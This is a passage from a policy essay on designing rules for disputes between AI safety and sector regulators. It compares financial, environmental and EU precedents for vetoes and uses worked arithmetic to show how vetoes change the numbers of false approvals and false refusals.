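Ministers' attention is unreliable, though. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July. He pledged to take personal charge of the risks after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI. The committee might therefore have taken a long time to settle a regulator's dispute that reached it in August, but could settle one in December quickly, perhaps too quickly.

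Companies can also reach ministers directly. In the days before the announcement, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them about the risks. A prime minister has good reason to have such conversations, but if the committee later had to decide whether to restrict one company's model, the other side in the dispute would want to know what that company had told him. A statute could require ministers to publish a note of any contact with the developer during a dispute.

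Fingleton wants the government to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and regulators to apply that standard without outside intervention in individual decisions. For AI, ministers could decide in advance how much extra help to attackers is acceptable in return for a given benefit to defenders, instead of ruling on each case. Such a standard is hard to write before anyone has seen the next model's abilities. If ministers make it too vague, the regulators will argue about what it means.

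### How the rules compare

| Rule and example | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final-decision body:** proposed nuclear commission | Unknown; the commission would set its own time limits | High if its members know each field; can call in experts | One named body, with public hearings outside defence | Moderate: the prime minister appoints the independent members, but ministers stay out of individual civil decisions |
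| **Joint consent:** California robotaxis | Slow to approve, quick to stop; Cruise's expansion took about eight months | Each agency judges its own subject | Divided, so each agency can point to the other's approval | Pressure on one agency can stop a launch; forcing one through takes pressure on both |
| **Board vote:** GDPR | 55 and 84 days in two cases, after much longer investigations | High when members do the same job; lower on a mixed board | Written reasons and court review, but many members share the blame | Low from any one government |
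| **Referral to the Commission:** EU AI Act | Up to six months in the 2024 text, with the national ban in force meanwhile | Depends on Commission staff and the evidence they receive | One institution decides, and the losing side can go to court | Moderate: member states and companies can lobby commissioners |
| **Elected leaders:** British AI Cabinet Committee | No deadline; could be days or months | Depends on advisers | Voters can remove ministers, but the discussion is private | High |

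The ratings for political pressure are judgements about how each body works, since nobody has measured that pressure across these cases. The speeds are not directly comparable because California's agencies were considering an expansion, while Europe's data protection authorities were deciding how to treat past conduct.

### Matching the rule to the disagreement

A small final-decision body is the best of the four options when a safety body wants to stop a system that a sector regulator would allow. It can include people who understand both the model and the field where firms use it, and it avoids a board on which the safety body is always outnumbered. In the banks' dispute, it would hear AISI and the FCA, apply whatever standard ministers had set, and decide by a fixed date. A provisional measure like those in the AI Act could apply in the meantime, as long as it expired if the deciding body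 missed its deadline.

A sector regulator usually needs no arbiter to withdraw a system that passed the safety body's tests. California's DMV did not need the CPUC's agreement to take Cruise off the road, and a medical regulator should not need AISI's agreement to withdraw the medical assistant. If AISI wanted to keep the assistant running to detect outbreaks, the dispute would be about which patients to put at risk. Ministers would be better placed to decide that, and they should have to publish their reasons.

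When regulators issue conflicting orders, they need a process that ends with one order. Requiring joint consent can make the conflict worse, because each regulator attaches its own conditions and a company may be unable to meet them all. The GDPR is a better model. The European Data Protection Board settles the disputed points, and the lead authority then issues a single decision that follows them. If two regulators disagreed over how long a developer keeps customers' data, neither could outvote the other, but a separate body with the final say could settle the dispute in the same way.

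None of the rules does much when each body leaves a problem to the other, because each rule starts with a proposal, an application or an objection. Joint consent makes both bodies look at a system before launch, but it does not make either of them monitor it afterwards. A separate part of Article 65 of the GDPR is more useful, because it lets the Board decide which authority is responsible when authorities disagree. An AI statute could give its final-decision body the same power and let anyone affected ask it to choose. The firms using the trading agents might prefer not to ask, so regulators would still need the duty to keep a case until another body accepts it.

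## Vetoes that one regulator already holds over another

Some legislatures have given one regulator a veto over another. In British finance, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, can stop the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) from acting against a bank. An AI safety body could be given a similar veto over sector regulators, but it would mostly need the power to block the release of AI systems, and the PRA's veto covers enforcement. If a law copied that veto unchanged, the safety body could stop a sector regulator from shutting down a dangerous system.

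### Section 3I of the Financial Services and Markets Act

Suppose the FCA finds that a large bank cheated two million customers, and proposes to make it repay them £3 billion by the end of the month. The PRA knows the bank is short of capital. If the order frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, the bank could collapse and damage others. If three conditions are met, section 3I of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the PRA direct the FCA to refrain from making the order.

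The first condition for the veto is that the FCA is "proposing" to use its powers over firms that the PRA has authorised, such as banks and insurers. The PRA cannot use the veto to reverse something the FCA has already done, so it has to learn of the plan before the FCA acts. The veto also covers some insolvency proceedings, including those against people who run a bank without permission. Most of the FCA's work falls outside the veto. The National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (2014) counted 26,000 firms whose conduct the FCA regulated and 1,700 that the PRA supervised, or about one in fifteen.

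The second condition is that, in the PRA's opinion, the FCA's action may do at least one of these things:

- threaten the stability of the UK financial system;
- make a PRA-authorised firm fail in a way that would harm that system;
- threaten the continuity of core services, such as everyday bank accounts and payments.

According to the statute's notes, the last of these took effect on 1 January 2019, but the two regulators' March 2024 agreement still describes it as awaiting a start date, so a drafter who borrows from British practice should work from the Act rather than the agreement.

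The third condition is that the PRA considers a direction necessary to avoid the danger. This is harder to meet than the other requirement in section 3I, *Power of PRA to require FCA to refrain from specified action*, that the PRA believe a disaster is possible. If the PRA could prevent the disaster in some other way, for instance by first getting the bank's owners to put in more capital, it would struggle to call a veto necessary. The FCA may disagree on both points, but the section makes the PRA's opinion the test.

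If the PRA meets the conditions, it can tell the FCA not to use a power at all, or not to use it in a particular manner. Section 3I does not let the PRA make the FCA do anything. In the example, the PRA could forbid the repayment order, or forbid only the deadline and leave the FCA free to spread the payments over two years. The second option protects depositors and still allows the cheated customers to be repaid, though later.

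A direction can last for a set period or until the PRA revokes it, which the PRA may do at any time. The Act sets no maximum length and requires no regular review, so a direction could outlast the emergency that justified it.

The FCA does not have to comply if it believes that doing so would conflict with the UK's international obligations. The FCA decides for itself whether this exception applies. Until the end of 2020, the exception also mentioned obligations under EU law. If Britain signed a treaty that required it to act against certain AI models, a similar exception would let a sector regulator act even if a safety body had directed it not to.

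The veto does not cover the FCA's powers under competition law. If the FCA were about to penalise the same bank for fixing prices with a rival, the PRA could not use section 3I to stop it, even if the penalty were just as dangerous to the bank.

#### Reasons and publicity

The PRA must consult the FCA before giving a direction, and must put the direction and its reasons in writing. Section 3L, *Further provisions about directions under section 3I or 3J*, also requires the PRA to publish both, give a copy to any particular firm concerned, and send a copy to the Treasury, which lays it before Parliament. Neither section provides for an appeal or allows ministers to override a direction.

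Publishing a direction could cause the panic it was meant to prevent, because depositors would learn that the PRA thinks their bank might not survive a fine. The Act therefore lets the PRA keep a direction secret if, after consulting the Treasury, it decides that publication would be against the public interest. Parliament does not see a secret direction either. The PRA must review the secrecy from time to time and publish the direction once the reason for secrecy has gone. An AI safety body would have a similar problem if explaining a direction meant describing a flaw that attackers could use.

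#### Stronger and weaker versions

British law contains several related powers that apply under different conditions. Under section 3J, the PRA can stop the FCA from acting on with-profits insurance policies, whose payouts depend partly on the insurer's discretion. The PRA only has to think a direction is "desirable" to advance its own objectives, which is a much easier test to meet than "necessary". It does not have to send these directions to the Treasury, and the Treasury does not have to lay them before Parliament.

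The FCA has its own veto over the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. According to Better Regulation's *Power of FCA to require Regulator to refrain from specified action*, the FCA can use it only if it believes that the Payment Systems Regulator's action may make it harder for the FCA to comply with its general duties, and that a direction is necessary to avoid this. The action need not pose a large-scale danger. In March 2025 the government announced plans to merge the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA, which would leave this veto without a purpose.

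Section 3M goes further than a veto. When only one of the two regulators supervises a financial group as a whole, it can order the other to use a power or to refrain from using it, but it cannot dictate the other's rules or general policy. A similar power would help when each body leaves a case to the other, such as a crash involving the trading agents.

The PRA, the stability regulator, needs the consent of the FCA, the conduct regulator, to authorise a bank. The regulators' agreement describes that consent as a power to veto. The National Audit Office found that new authorisations involving both regulators took three weeks longer on average in 2013 than under the single regulator they replaced. Under another provision reproduced by Better Regulation, the PRA can direct the FCA not to approve some takeovers of financial firms unless the FCA attaches conditions that the PRA specifies.

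### The steps before a veto

The FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Bank of England, signed on 26 March 2024, sets out how the two regulators are supposed to avoid needing the section 3I veto. Each consults the other early on policies that could affect the other's objectives. If they look likely to impose incompatible requirements, the matter goes to the FCA's chief executive and the Bank's deputy governor for prudential regulation, who runs the PRA. If necessary, it then goes to the FCA's board and the Prudential Regulation Committee, the PRA's governing body. In enforcement cases, each regulator consults the other after forming a provisional view and before issuing a formal notice to the firm.

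If the PRA still wants to use its veto, the deputy governor should ask to meet the FCA's chief executive to explain the plan, or telephone if there is no time to meet. The PRA must make every effort to make sure the FCA understands its thinking, and should try not to prevent the FCA from meeting its own objectives. The Prudential Regulation Committee then makes the final decision.

The FCA's chief executive has a seat on that committee, and the deputy governor has one on the FCA's board. The seats exist to help the regulators coordinate, but they also mean that the chief executive can attend when the committee considers overruling the FCA. The memorandum's steps for a veto do not require the chief executive to leave or abstain. It is useful for the committee to hear from a well-informed opponent of the veto, as long as the chief executive cannot decide the outcome. An AI statute that copied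 the cross-membership should specify whether the regulator facing a veto may vote.

The memorandum sets no deadline for any of these steps. The PRA has good reason to hurry, because it can no longer use its veto once the FCA has acted.

No direction under section 3I appears to have been published since the regime began in April 2013. The PRA may still have given one, because the Act allows secret directions. The National Audit Office reported at the end of the regime's first year that the two regulators' objectives can "by their nature conflict" and that the regulators were managing the conflicts through their coordination procedures. It recommended that they build up a record of how they had handled such cases. A complete public record of those cases would be better evidence about the veto than the absence of published directions.

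### What sets off the catastrophe

Parliament gave the PRA this veto because a regulator's action can cause a bank to fail. A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. It can keep operating as long as most customers believe it will survive, but a large fine, or news that a regulator has lost confidence in the managers, can end that belief within hours. The safest course may then be to leave the bank alone for now, even if it has behaved badly.

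With AI, the harm regulators fear usually comes from letting a system run. The medical assistant could help someone modify a virus while it is answering questions, but once the developer switches it off, the danger ends or at least stops growing.

Suppose a legislature copied section 3I and replaced the names. AISI could now forbid a sector regulator to act against a frontier model if it thought that the action might cause severe harm and that a direction was necessary. The clause would then work as follows on the medical assistant:

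1. The medical regulator wants to withdraw the assistant because it gets doses wrong. AISI can block the withdrawal, and the assistant stays in use.
2. The medical regulator approves the assistant, and AISI finds that it gives dangerous help with viruses. On the natural reading of the clause, AISI can block "action against" a model, so it cannot block the approval.
3. The medical regulator does nothing, although AISI has warned it. There is no proposed action, so AISI has nothing to veto.

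AISI would have no use for its power in the second and third cases, where the public most needs a safety body. In the first case, it could use the power only to keep a faulty product on the market. A careful safety body would rarely want to do that, but a company facing an order from the medical regulator would have a reason to lobby AISI to intervene, and could argue that its model protected the country in some way.

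A drafter could amend the copy to let the safety body block any "exercise of a power", including a decision to approve, but this would fix the second case only if the system needed approval. Most AI products can go on sale without anyone's approval, so a veto over regulators' decisions would not stop their release. A veto over release has to bind the developer as well as the other regulator.

Section 3I would also not cover the model's developer in finance. It applies to FCA action in relation to PRA-authorised firms, and a developer that supplies software to banks is normally not one. If the Treasury designated the developer as a critical third party, a different regime would apply. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the FCA and the Bank of England* for critical third parties, the regulators consult one another before using their powers, through a forum that does not take decisions.

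### When stopping a system is the dangerous act

There are exceptions, and some closely resemble a bank run. Imagine that 200 hospitals use the medical assistant to check prescriptions, and many have let their older checking systems lapse. The medical regulator discovers an error that affects one prescription in 10,000 and orders the assistant switched off that night. The next day, tired doctors working without any check could make many more mistakes than the assistant would have. The order might be justified but too sudden.

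Abruptly stopping the trading agents could also cause harm. Forty firms might be left holding shares they had meant to sell within minutes, with no staff ready to take over. In cyber defence, the partners who lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 could not use it to repair flaws.

Even here, a safety body is an odd choice to hold the veto. The PRA is well placed to judge whether a fine will break a bank because it supervises the bank's capital. AISI knows much less than the medical regulator about how hospitals check prescriptions, and the central bank knows what would happen if forty firms stopped trading. If AISI could order a shutdown, there would be a stronger case for letting these regulators ask for a delay than for giving AISI a veto over them.

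A safety body does have the relevant knowledge when another regulator's order would weaken a protection against severe harm or help a dangerous model spread. A data protection regulator might order a developer to delete records that investigators need to trace attempted misuse. A competition authority might make a dominant developer share its model with rivals whose security is poor. A regulator might publish enough detail about a flaw for criminals to exploit it before the developer fixes it. In each case the enforcement action could cause the harm, as it can in banking. Copying section 3I's exclusion for competition powers would therefore be a mistake, because it would remove the veto in one of the few cases that justify it.

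The most useful part of section 3I for these exceptions is the power to forbid action in a specified *manner*, which can leave the other regulator's decision largely intact. A safety body could require the competition authority to exclude from its order any rivals that lack adequate security. In the hospitals' case, whoever held the power could allow the shutdown but require two weeks' notice.

### The American veto over consumer finance rules

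The United States also lets financial stability override consumer protection, but it gives that power to a council. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes rules on loans, credit cards and similar products, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members include the heads of the main financial regulators. The Council can set aside a Bureau rule if it finds that the rule would endanger the soundness of the banking system or the stability of the financial system.

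The Financial Stability Oversight Council can set aside a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule by a two-thirds vote of the members then serving. The Council has ten voting members, including the Bureau's own director, so seven must agree when every seat is filled. An agency that wants a rule set aside must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the Bureau, and must file a petition within ten days of the rule's official publication. The Council's chair, the Treasury secretary, can suspend the rule for up to 90 days while the members consider the petition. If they do not decide in time, the rule stands.

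The Council must meet a stricter legal test than the PRA. The PRA needs to think that the FCA's action *may* cause serious harm, while the Council must find that the rule *would* put the financial system at risk. The Council can set aside only rules, so it could not stop the Bureau from suing a particular bank. Losing parties can ask a court to review a decision to set a rule aside.

The Council is not known to have set aside any rule, so the courts have had no such decision to review. The best-known near miss came in 2017, after the Bureau restricted contract terms that stop customers from joining together to sue their bank. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, said the rule might threaten banks' soundness and asked for the Bureau's data. He did not petition the Council before the deadline, and Congress repealed the rule that autumn by simple majorities,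 which was easier for the banks' supporters than winning the seven Council votes needed to set it aside.

For AI, the Council's veto has the same problem as section 3I because it can only remove protections. A council of AI regulators with this power could set aside a rule that restrained developers but could not stop a model. The two-thirds requirement is an advantage over a single regulator's veto because one captured or mistaken agency cannot use the power alone.

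### The American veto over dumping sites

A veto in American environmental law is much closer to what an AI safety body would need. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act of 1972, a company that wants to dump rock or earth into a river or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can forbid the use of a site if the dumping would have an "unacceptable adverse effect" on water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation. The EPA must give notice, offer a public hearing, consult the Corps and publish its reasons.

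The Corps decides by default, and its permit takes effect unless the EPA intervenes. Once the EPA formally begins to consider a veto, the Corps withholds the permit until the EPA finishes, so the site stays undamaged during the dispute. The EPA's power is close to a veto over release, because using it stops the hazardous activity. If the EPA wrongly vetoes a project, the loss is a mine or reservoir that nobody builds.

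In January 2023 the EPA vetoed the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska, its 14th veto in just over 50 years. The Army Corps of Engineers authorised tens of thousands of activities a year over that period. Unusually, the Corps had already refused the mine a permit in 2020, but the veto blocked the site even if the Corps later changed its mind. The mine's developer and the state of Alaska challenged the veto in federal court in 2024.

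Two earlier lawsuits settled questions that an AI statute would also raise. In the first, a Virginia county wanted to build a reservoir that the Army Corps of Engineers was willing to permit. The EPA vetoed it because it would damage wetlands and wildlife. In 1993 a federal appeals court held in *James City County v. EPA* that the EPA could base its veto on environmental harm alone and did not have to weigh the county's need for water.

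If AISI had a veto on the same terms, it could keep the model from the banks because thieves might use it, without considering how many flaws the banks would leave unrepaired. Such a veto makes the safety body's job clearer and its decisions faster, but somebody else must weigh the benefits. A legislature that wants the safety body to weigh them should write that duty into the statute, because a court may otherwise decide that the body doesn't have to.

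The second lawsuit was about whether the EPA could veto a permit that the Corps had already issued. The Corps gave a coal company, Mingo Logan, a permit for the Spruce No. 1 mine in West Virginia in 2007. Four years later, the EPA withdrew permission for most of the dumping. The company sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2013 because the Clean Water Act lets the EPA withdraw a site "whenever" it finds unacceptable harm. The same court upheld the EPA's reasons in 2016, by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, Brett Kavanaugh, thought the EPA should have considered what the withdrawal would cost the company.

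A late veto is valuable for AI because testers often discover what a model can do only after its release. But it means that no approval is final, and a hospital might hesitate to rely on a model that could be withdrawn after four years. The EPA's veto is also easier to enforce because a disposal site stays in one place, whereas a model published for download continues to run on other people's computers after a veto.

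| Veto | What it stops | What its holder must find | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA over the FCA | Action concerning banks and insurers | The action may endanger the financial system, a firm important to it, or core services, and a veto is necessary | No published direction |
| Oversight Council over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | A new rule on consumer finance | The rule would put the banking or financial system at risk | None known |
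| EPA over the Army Corps of Engineers | Dumping at a particular site | Unacceptable harm to water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation | 14 by January 2023 |

### Australia's twin peaks without a veto

Australia, which pioneered the twin peaks model in the late 1990s, did not include an equivalent of section 3I. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates conduct. The Reserve Bank of Australia also has responsibilities for stability, so the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) calls "Three Peaks" a more accurate name.

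The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) must consult the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) before it suspends or cancels the financial services licence of a company that APRA regulates, but APRA cannot veto the decision. The agencies otherwise rely on written agreements and on regular meetings with the Reserve Bank and the Treasury. In 2019, a royal commission on misconduct in banking found that cooperation between APRA and ASIC needed strengthening. Parliament responded by requiring them to cooperate and share information, but again did not give APRA a veto.

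Australia shows that a country can give financial stability and conduct to separate regulators without letting one overrule the other, but it is weaker evidence that a veto is unnecessary. Australia has a few very large banks, and none of them failed in the 2008 crisis, so ASIC has seldom had to choose between punishing a bank and keeping it solvent. Observers would also find it hard to tell if ASIC had chosen to go easy on a fragile bank.

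### What rare use can mean

A veto's rare use does not show that it is harmless, as supporters can argue, or pointless, as opponents can argue, without evidence of what the regulators did instead of using it.

One explanation is deterrence. If the FCA expects the PRA to block a large repayment order, it may propose smaller payments from the start. The veto then changes decisions without anyone using it, and customers may receive less money than the FCA thinks they deserve. The EPA's veto probably has some of this effect on mining companies. They can change their plans when EPA officials first object, and the EPA has used its veto 14 times, which makes the threat believable.

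Another explanation is that cooperation works. The FCA may tell the PRA about its plans early, learn that a bank is short of capital and agree to a later deadline that both consider sensible. If so, the agreement comes from consultation and information-sharing, which Australia has without a veto.

A regulator may also decide to tolerate a danger rather than use its veto, even when it privately believes the veto is justified. A published direction could start a bank run, and a secret one could embarrass both regulators if it leaked. On the American Oversight Council, an agency has ten days to bring its case and must then persuade most of its colleagues to vote against another member's rule.

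Each of these explanations would leave different evidence in the regulators' files. If the veto worked as a deterrent, the files would contain FCA proposals that staff weakened because they feared it. If the regulators cooperated well, both would have changed their plans after hearing new facts. If the drawbacks of using the veto were too great, there would be cases in which the PRA saw a serious danger but let the FCA go ahead. The FCA memorandum already requires half-yearly reviews of how well coordination is working and a summary in each regulator's annual report, so the regulators could collect this evidence as part of that process.

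An AI safety body's vetoes over model releases might not stay rare. The PRA has to act only when a fragile firm faces a large enforcement action, which seldom happens. A safety body would have to decide whether to object to every new frontier model, and developers release these every few months.

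## How a veto changes the number of wrong decisions

A safety body with a veto over release would stop some systems that are safe. How many mistakes the veto prevents and how many it adds depends on how often each body errs and whether the bodies err on the same systems.

### A thousand invented systems

Suppose companies want to release 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and two regulators examine every system. Each regulator misses 20% of the dangerous systems and refuses 10% of the safe ones. Their mistakes are independent, so the second regulator is no more likely to miss a dangerous system that the first missed than one that the first caught. These numbers are hypothetical and don't describe any real regulator.

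If one body decides alone, it makes 100 × 0.2 = 20 false approvals and 900 × 0.1 = 90 false refusals.

If the second body can veto a release, a dangerous system gets through only when both bodies miss it. That happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so there are 4 false approvals. Both bodies approve a safe system 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the other 19% of safe systems, 171 of them, stay off the market.

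A veto over enforcement has the opposite effect, because a system stops only when both bodies want it stopped. Both recognise a dangerous system 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so 36 dangerous systems keep running. Both wrongly judge a safe system dangerous only 1% of the time, so they stop 9 safe systems.

For other numbers, let *D* be the number of dangerous systems, *S* the number of safe ones, *m* the chance that a body misses a dangerous system and *r* the chance that it refuses a safe one:

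| Rule | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | *Dm* = 20 | *Sr* = 90 |
| Either body can stop a system (veto over release, joint consent) | *Dm*² = 4 | *S*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] = 171 |
| A system stops only if both agree (veto over enforcement) | *D*[1 − (1 − *m*)²] = 36 | *Sr*² = 9 |

### When the first veto pays

Compared with one body deciding alone, the veto over release prevents 16 false approvals and adds 81 false refusals. The veto is worthwhile if a false approval is more than 81 ÷ 16, or about 5.1, times as harmful as a false refusal. In symbols, this threshold is *Sr*(1 − *r*) ÷ *Dm*(1 − *m*).

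The disagreements give the same ratio. The two bodies agree about 806 of the 1,000 systems, so a rule for settling disputes affects only the other 194, of which 32 are dangerous and 162 are safe. A veto over release stops all 194, while a veto over enforcement lets them all run. Safe systems outnumber dangerous ones by about 5.1 to 1, so stopping the whole group is worthwhile only if each dangerous system would do at least about 5.1 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one.

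When two equally good bodies disagree, letting one of them decide alone wrongly approves half of the dangerous systems in dispute and wrongly refuses half of the safe ones. Its error rates are therefore midway between those of the two vetoes, so it is never the least harmful of the three rules, ignoring the cost of a second examination. If a false approval is only three times as harmful as a false refusal, the least harmful rule is to stop a system only when both bodies want to. That may suit a chatbot that sometimes gives clumsy pension advice, but it would be a poor rule for one that helps people make viruses.

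In the banks' dispute, suppose that withholding a safe code scanner costs £10 million in thefts the banks could have prevented with it. The veto then saves more than it costs if the average dangerous release costs more than about £51 million. That average is hard to estimate because most dangerous releases might do little harm and one might do billions of pounds' worth. A refused system can also return after repairs, as Fable 5 did, so wrongly refusing a safe system costs less than banning it permanently.

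The break-even depends heavily on the inputs. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous, it rises from about 5 to about 56, because nearly every system the veto stops is safe. If 100 are dangerous but each body refuses only 2% of safe systems, it falls to 1.1. A safety body that wants to justify its veto therefore has as much reason to reduce its false alarms as its misses.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out the general form of this trade-off. They compared economies in which firms or bureaus choose among projects that might make or lose money. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another. If each firm or bureau accepts a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy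 with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

The second figure is always at least as large as the first, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones under any definition of good and bad. Joint consent works like the hierarchy, and a veto over enforcement works like the polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz also found that the polyarchy does better relative to the hierarchy when more of the projects are good, which is why the break-even for a release veto rises when dangerous systems are rare.

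### A veto and the last word

A statute might provide that "the view of the safety body shall prevail". This rule produces different mistakes from a veto, because it also lets the safety body release a system that the other body wants to stop.

In the example, the safety body approves 97 systems that the sector regulator refuses, 16 of them dangerous and 81 safe. If either body can veto a system, all 97 stay off the market. If the safety body's view prevails, all 97 go ahead, and the totals are 20 false approvals and 90 false refusals, the same as if the sector regulator did not exist. A drafter who wants the benefit of two examinations should therefore avoid the word "prevail", though one who trusts the safety body much more than the sector regulator might prefer that rule.

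The bodies are unlikely to be equally good at everything. Suppose the medical regulator misses 60% of systems with dangerous biological abilities, while the safety body still misses 20% and both refuse 10% of safe systems. Adding the safety body's veto to the medical regulator's approval cuts false approvals from 60 to 12 and adds 81 false refusals, which is worthwhile if a false approval is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false refusal. Adding the medical regulator's veto to the safety body's approval also adds 81 false refusals but only cuts false approvals from 20 to 12, so a false approval would have to be more than about 10 times as bad. Each body's veto is most useful on subjects it understands better than the other body does. The figures would reverse for errors in drug doses.

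A third body that examines only the disputed systems can reduce both kinds of mistake. If it is as accurate as the first two and judges independently, it reviews 194 systems, approving 6.4 of the 32 dangerous ones and refusing 16.2 of the 162 safe ones. Adding the mistakes on which the first two bodies agreed gives about 10 false approvals and 25 false refusals, both well below the totals for a single body. This arithmetic supports the final-decision body that Fingleton proposed for nuclear power.

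This calculation assumes that disputed systems are no harder to judge than the rest, which is optimistic, since two sets of experts have already disagreed about them. If the third body's decisions were no better than coin tosses, the totals would go back to 20 and 90. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calculates how many members a committee should have, and how many must agree, from the circumstances, including the cost of each extra evaluation.

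### The lone blocker

Each further veto prevents fewer false approvals than the one before. A third body with a veto over release would reduce false approvals from 4 to fewer than 1, but would raise false refusals from 171 to about 244. Adding it is worthwhile only if a false approval is at least about 23 times as harmful as a false refusal. If AISI and 19 other British regulators all held vetoes and made mistakes independently at these rates, they would stop about 791 of the 900 safe systems.

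Under a veto, a single mistaken objector is enough to block a good proposal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the opposite case, in which a single mistaken enthusiast is enough to make a harmful step happen. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. If each acts on personal judgment, the step happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic person can take it without the others' agreement.

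*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Twenty countries might each be able to license a model for download, after which its files could spread anywhere. If each country independently misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, at least one will approve about 99 of every 100 dangerous models. A release veto instead lets any one body block a model, so the most pessimistic body decides.

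A lone objector could treat its colleagues' approval as evidence that a system is safe. In the example, each body flags 80 dangerous systems and 90 safe ones, so a system it flags has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If the other body has approved the same system, the chance falls to 16%. If three other equally good bodies had approved it, the chance would be about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone in such situations. For a regulator, it would mean thinking hard before being the only one to object.

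But the other regulators' silence is evidence only if they have checked for the danger themselves. If AISI is the only one of twenty regulators that has tested a model for dangerous biology, the approval of the other nineteen is almost no evidence about that risk, and a rule that pressed AISI to conform would disregard the only useful test. There is also little historical support for conformity as a general rule. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the principle does not clearly pass when tested on past cases.

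### Approving against one's own tests

So far each body has refused whatever its own test flags, but a body that thinks ahead might not. Its refusal changes the outcome only when the other body approves, and in those cases a flagged system is dangerous only 16% of the time. If the body considers a false approval three times as bad as a false refusal, it can expect to do less harm by ignoring its own test and approving. If both bodies reason this way, systems that both tests flagged can go on sale.

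*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) found this problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may conclude that the others saw evidence of guilt, and vote to convict too. In their model, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows.

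With two regulators, a body that thinks ahead still refuses the systems it flags when the ratio is above the break-even value of 5.1. Its reasoning therefore weakens the veto only in cases where the veto was not worth having. With three vetoes, the ratio must be above about 23 for a body to keep refusing the systems it flags. Giving vetoes to more bodies therefore widens the range of cases in which each is tempted to approve a flagged system and rely on the others to refuse it.

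People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put subjects in groups of three or six, gave each a private clue, and varied whether conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could talk before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence. The theory matched individual votes better than it matched the groups' final decisions.

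*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real juries to the model, discussion and mistrials. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and if they vote sincerely, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Regulators are more like these jurors than like jurors who cannot talk, since they can exchange test results before deciding and can send a system back to its developer. This result is a reason to require each regulator to record its own test findings before it learns the other's conclusion.

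### When both bodies rely on the same tests

A second examination helps only to the extent that it can catch what the first missed. Suppose the two bodies read the same test report for half of the systems and reach the same conclusion, but judge the other half independently. False approvals are then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, three times the 4 expected if all judgments were independent. False refusals fall from 171 to about 131.

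The veto now prevents 8 false approvals and adds about 41 false refusals, so it still breaks even when a false approval is about 5.1 times as bad as a false refusal. When the two bodies tend to make the same judgments, the veto prevents fewer false approvals and adds fewer false refusals, but the second body still needs offices and staff.

A veto does worse if the regulators share blind spots but not reasons for refusing, which is quite likely. If a test report doesn't cover viruses, everyone who relies on it will miss that danger, whereas a medical regulator and a data protection regulator will each have their own reasons to refuse a safe product. If only their misses overlap, the veto prevents 8 false approvals but still adds all 81 false refusals. The veto then breaks even only if a false approval is about 10 times as harmful as a false refusal, double the earlier ratio.

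This is a problem for proposals such as the Tony Blair Institute's, in which sector regulators would use AISI's findings and tools. The regulators would save money and understand the models better, but their agreement with AISI would be weaker evidence that AISI was right. A sector regulator could keep some independence by running a few tests of its own or collecting reports from hospitals and banks that use the system.

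After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that such efforts can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. One way this can happen is through a common-mode error, a fault that disables all the components at once. An extra engine helps an aircraft if another engine stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard at a nuclear site might be working for the thieves.

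For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably security. If two bodies hold a model's files or the details of an unrepaired flaw, thieves have two places to break into. Counts of false approvals leave out this danger, which grows with each body the law adds to the process.

Pressure from one decision-maker can also stop another from judging independently. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger formally needed the agreement of both NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, so either could have stopped it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

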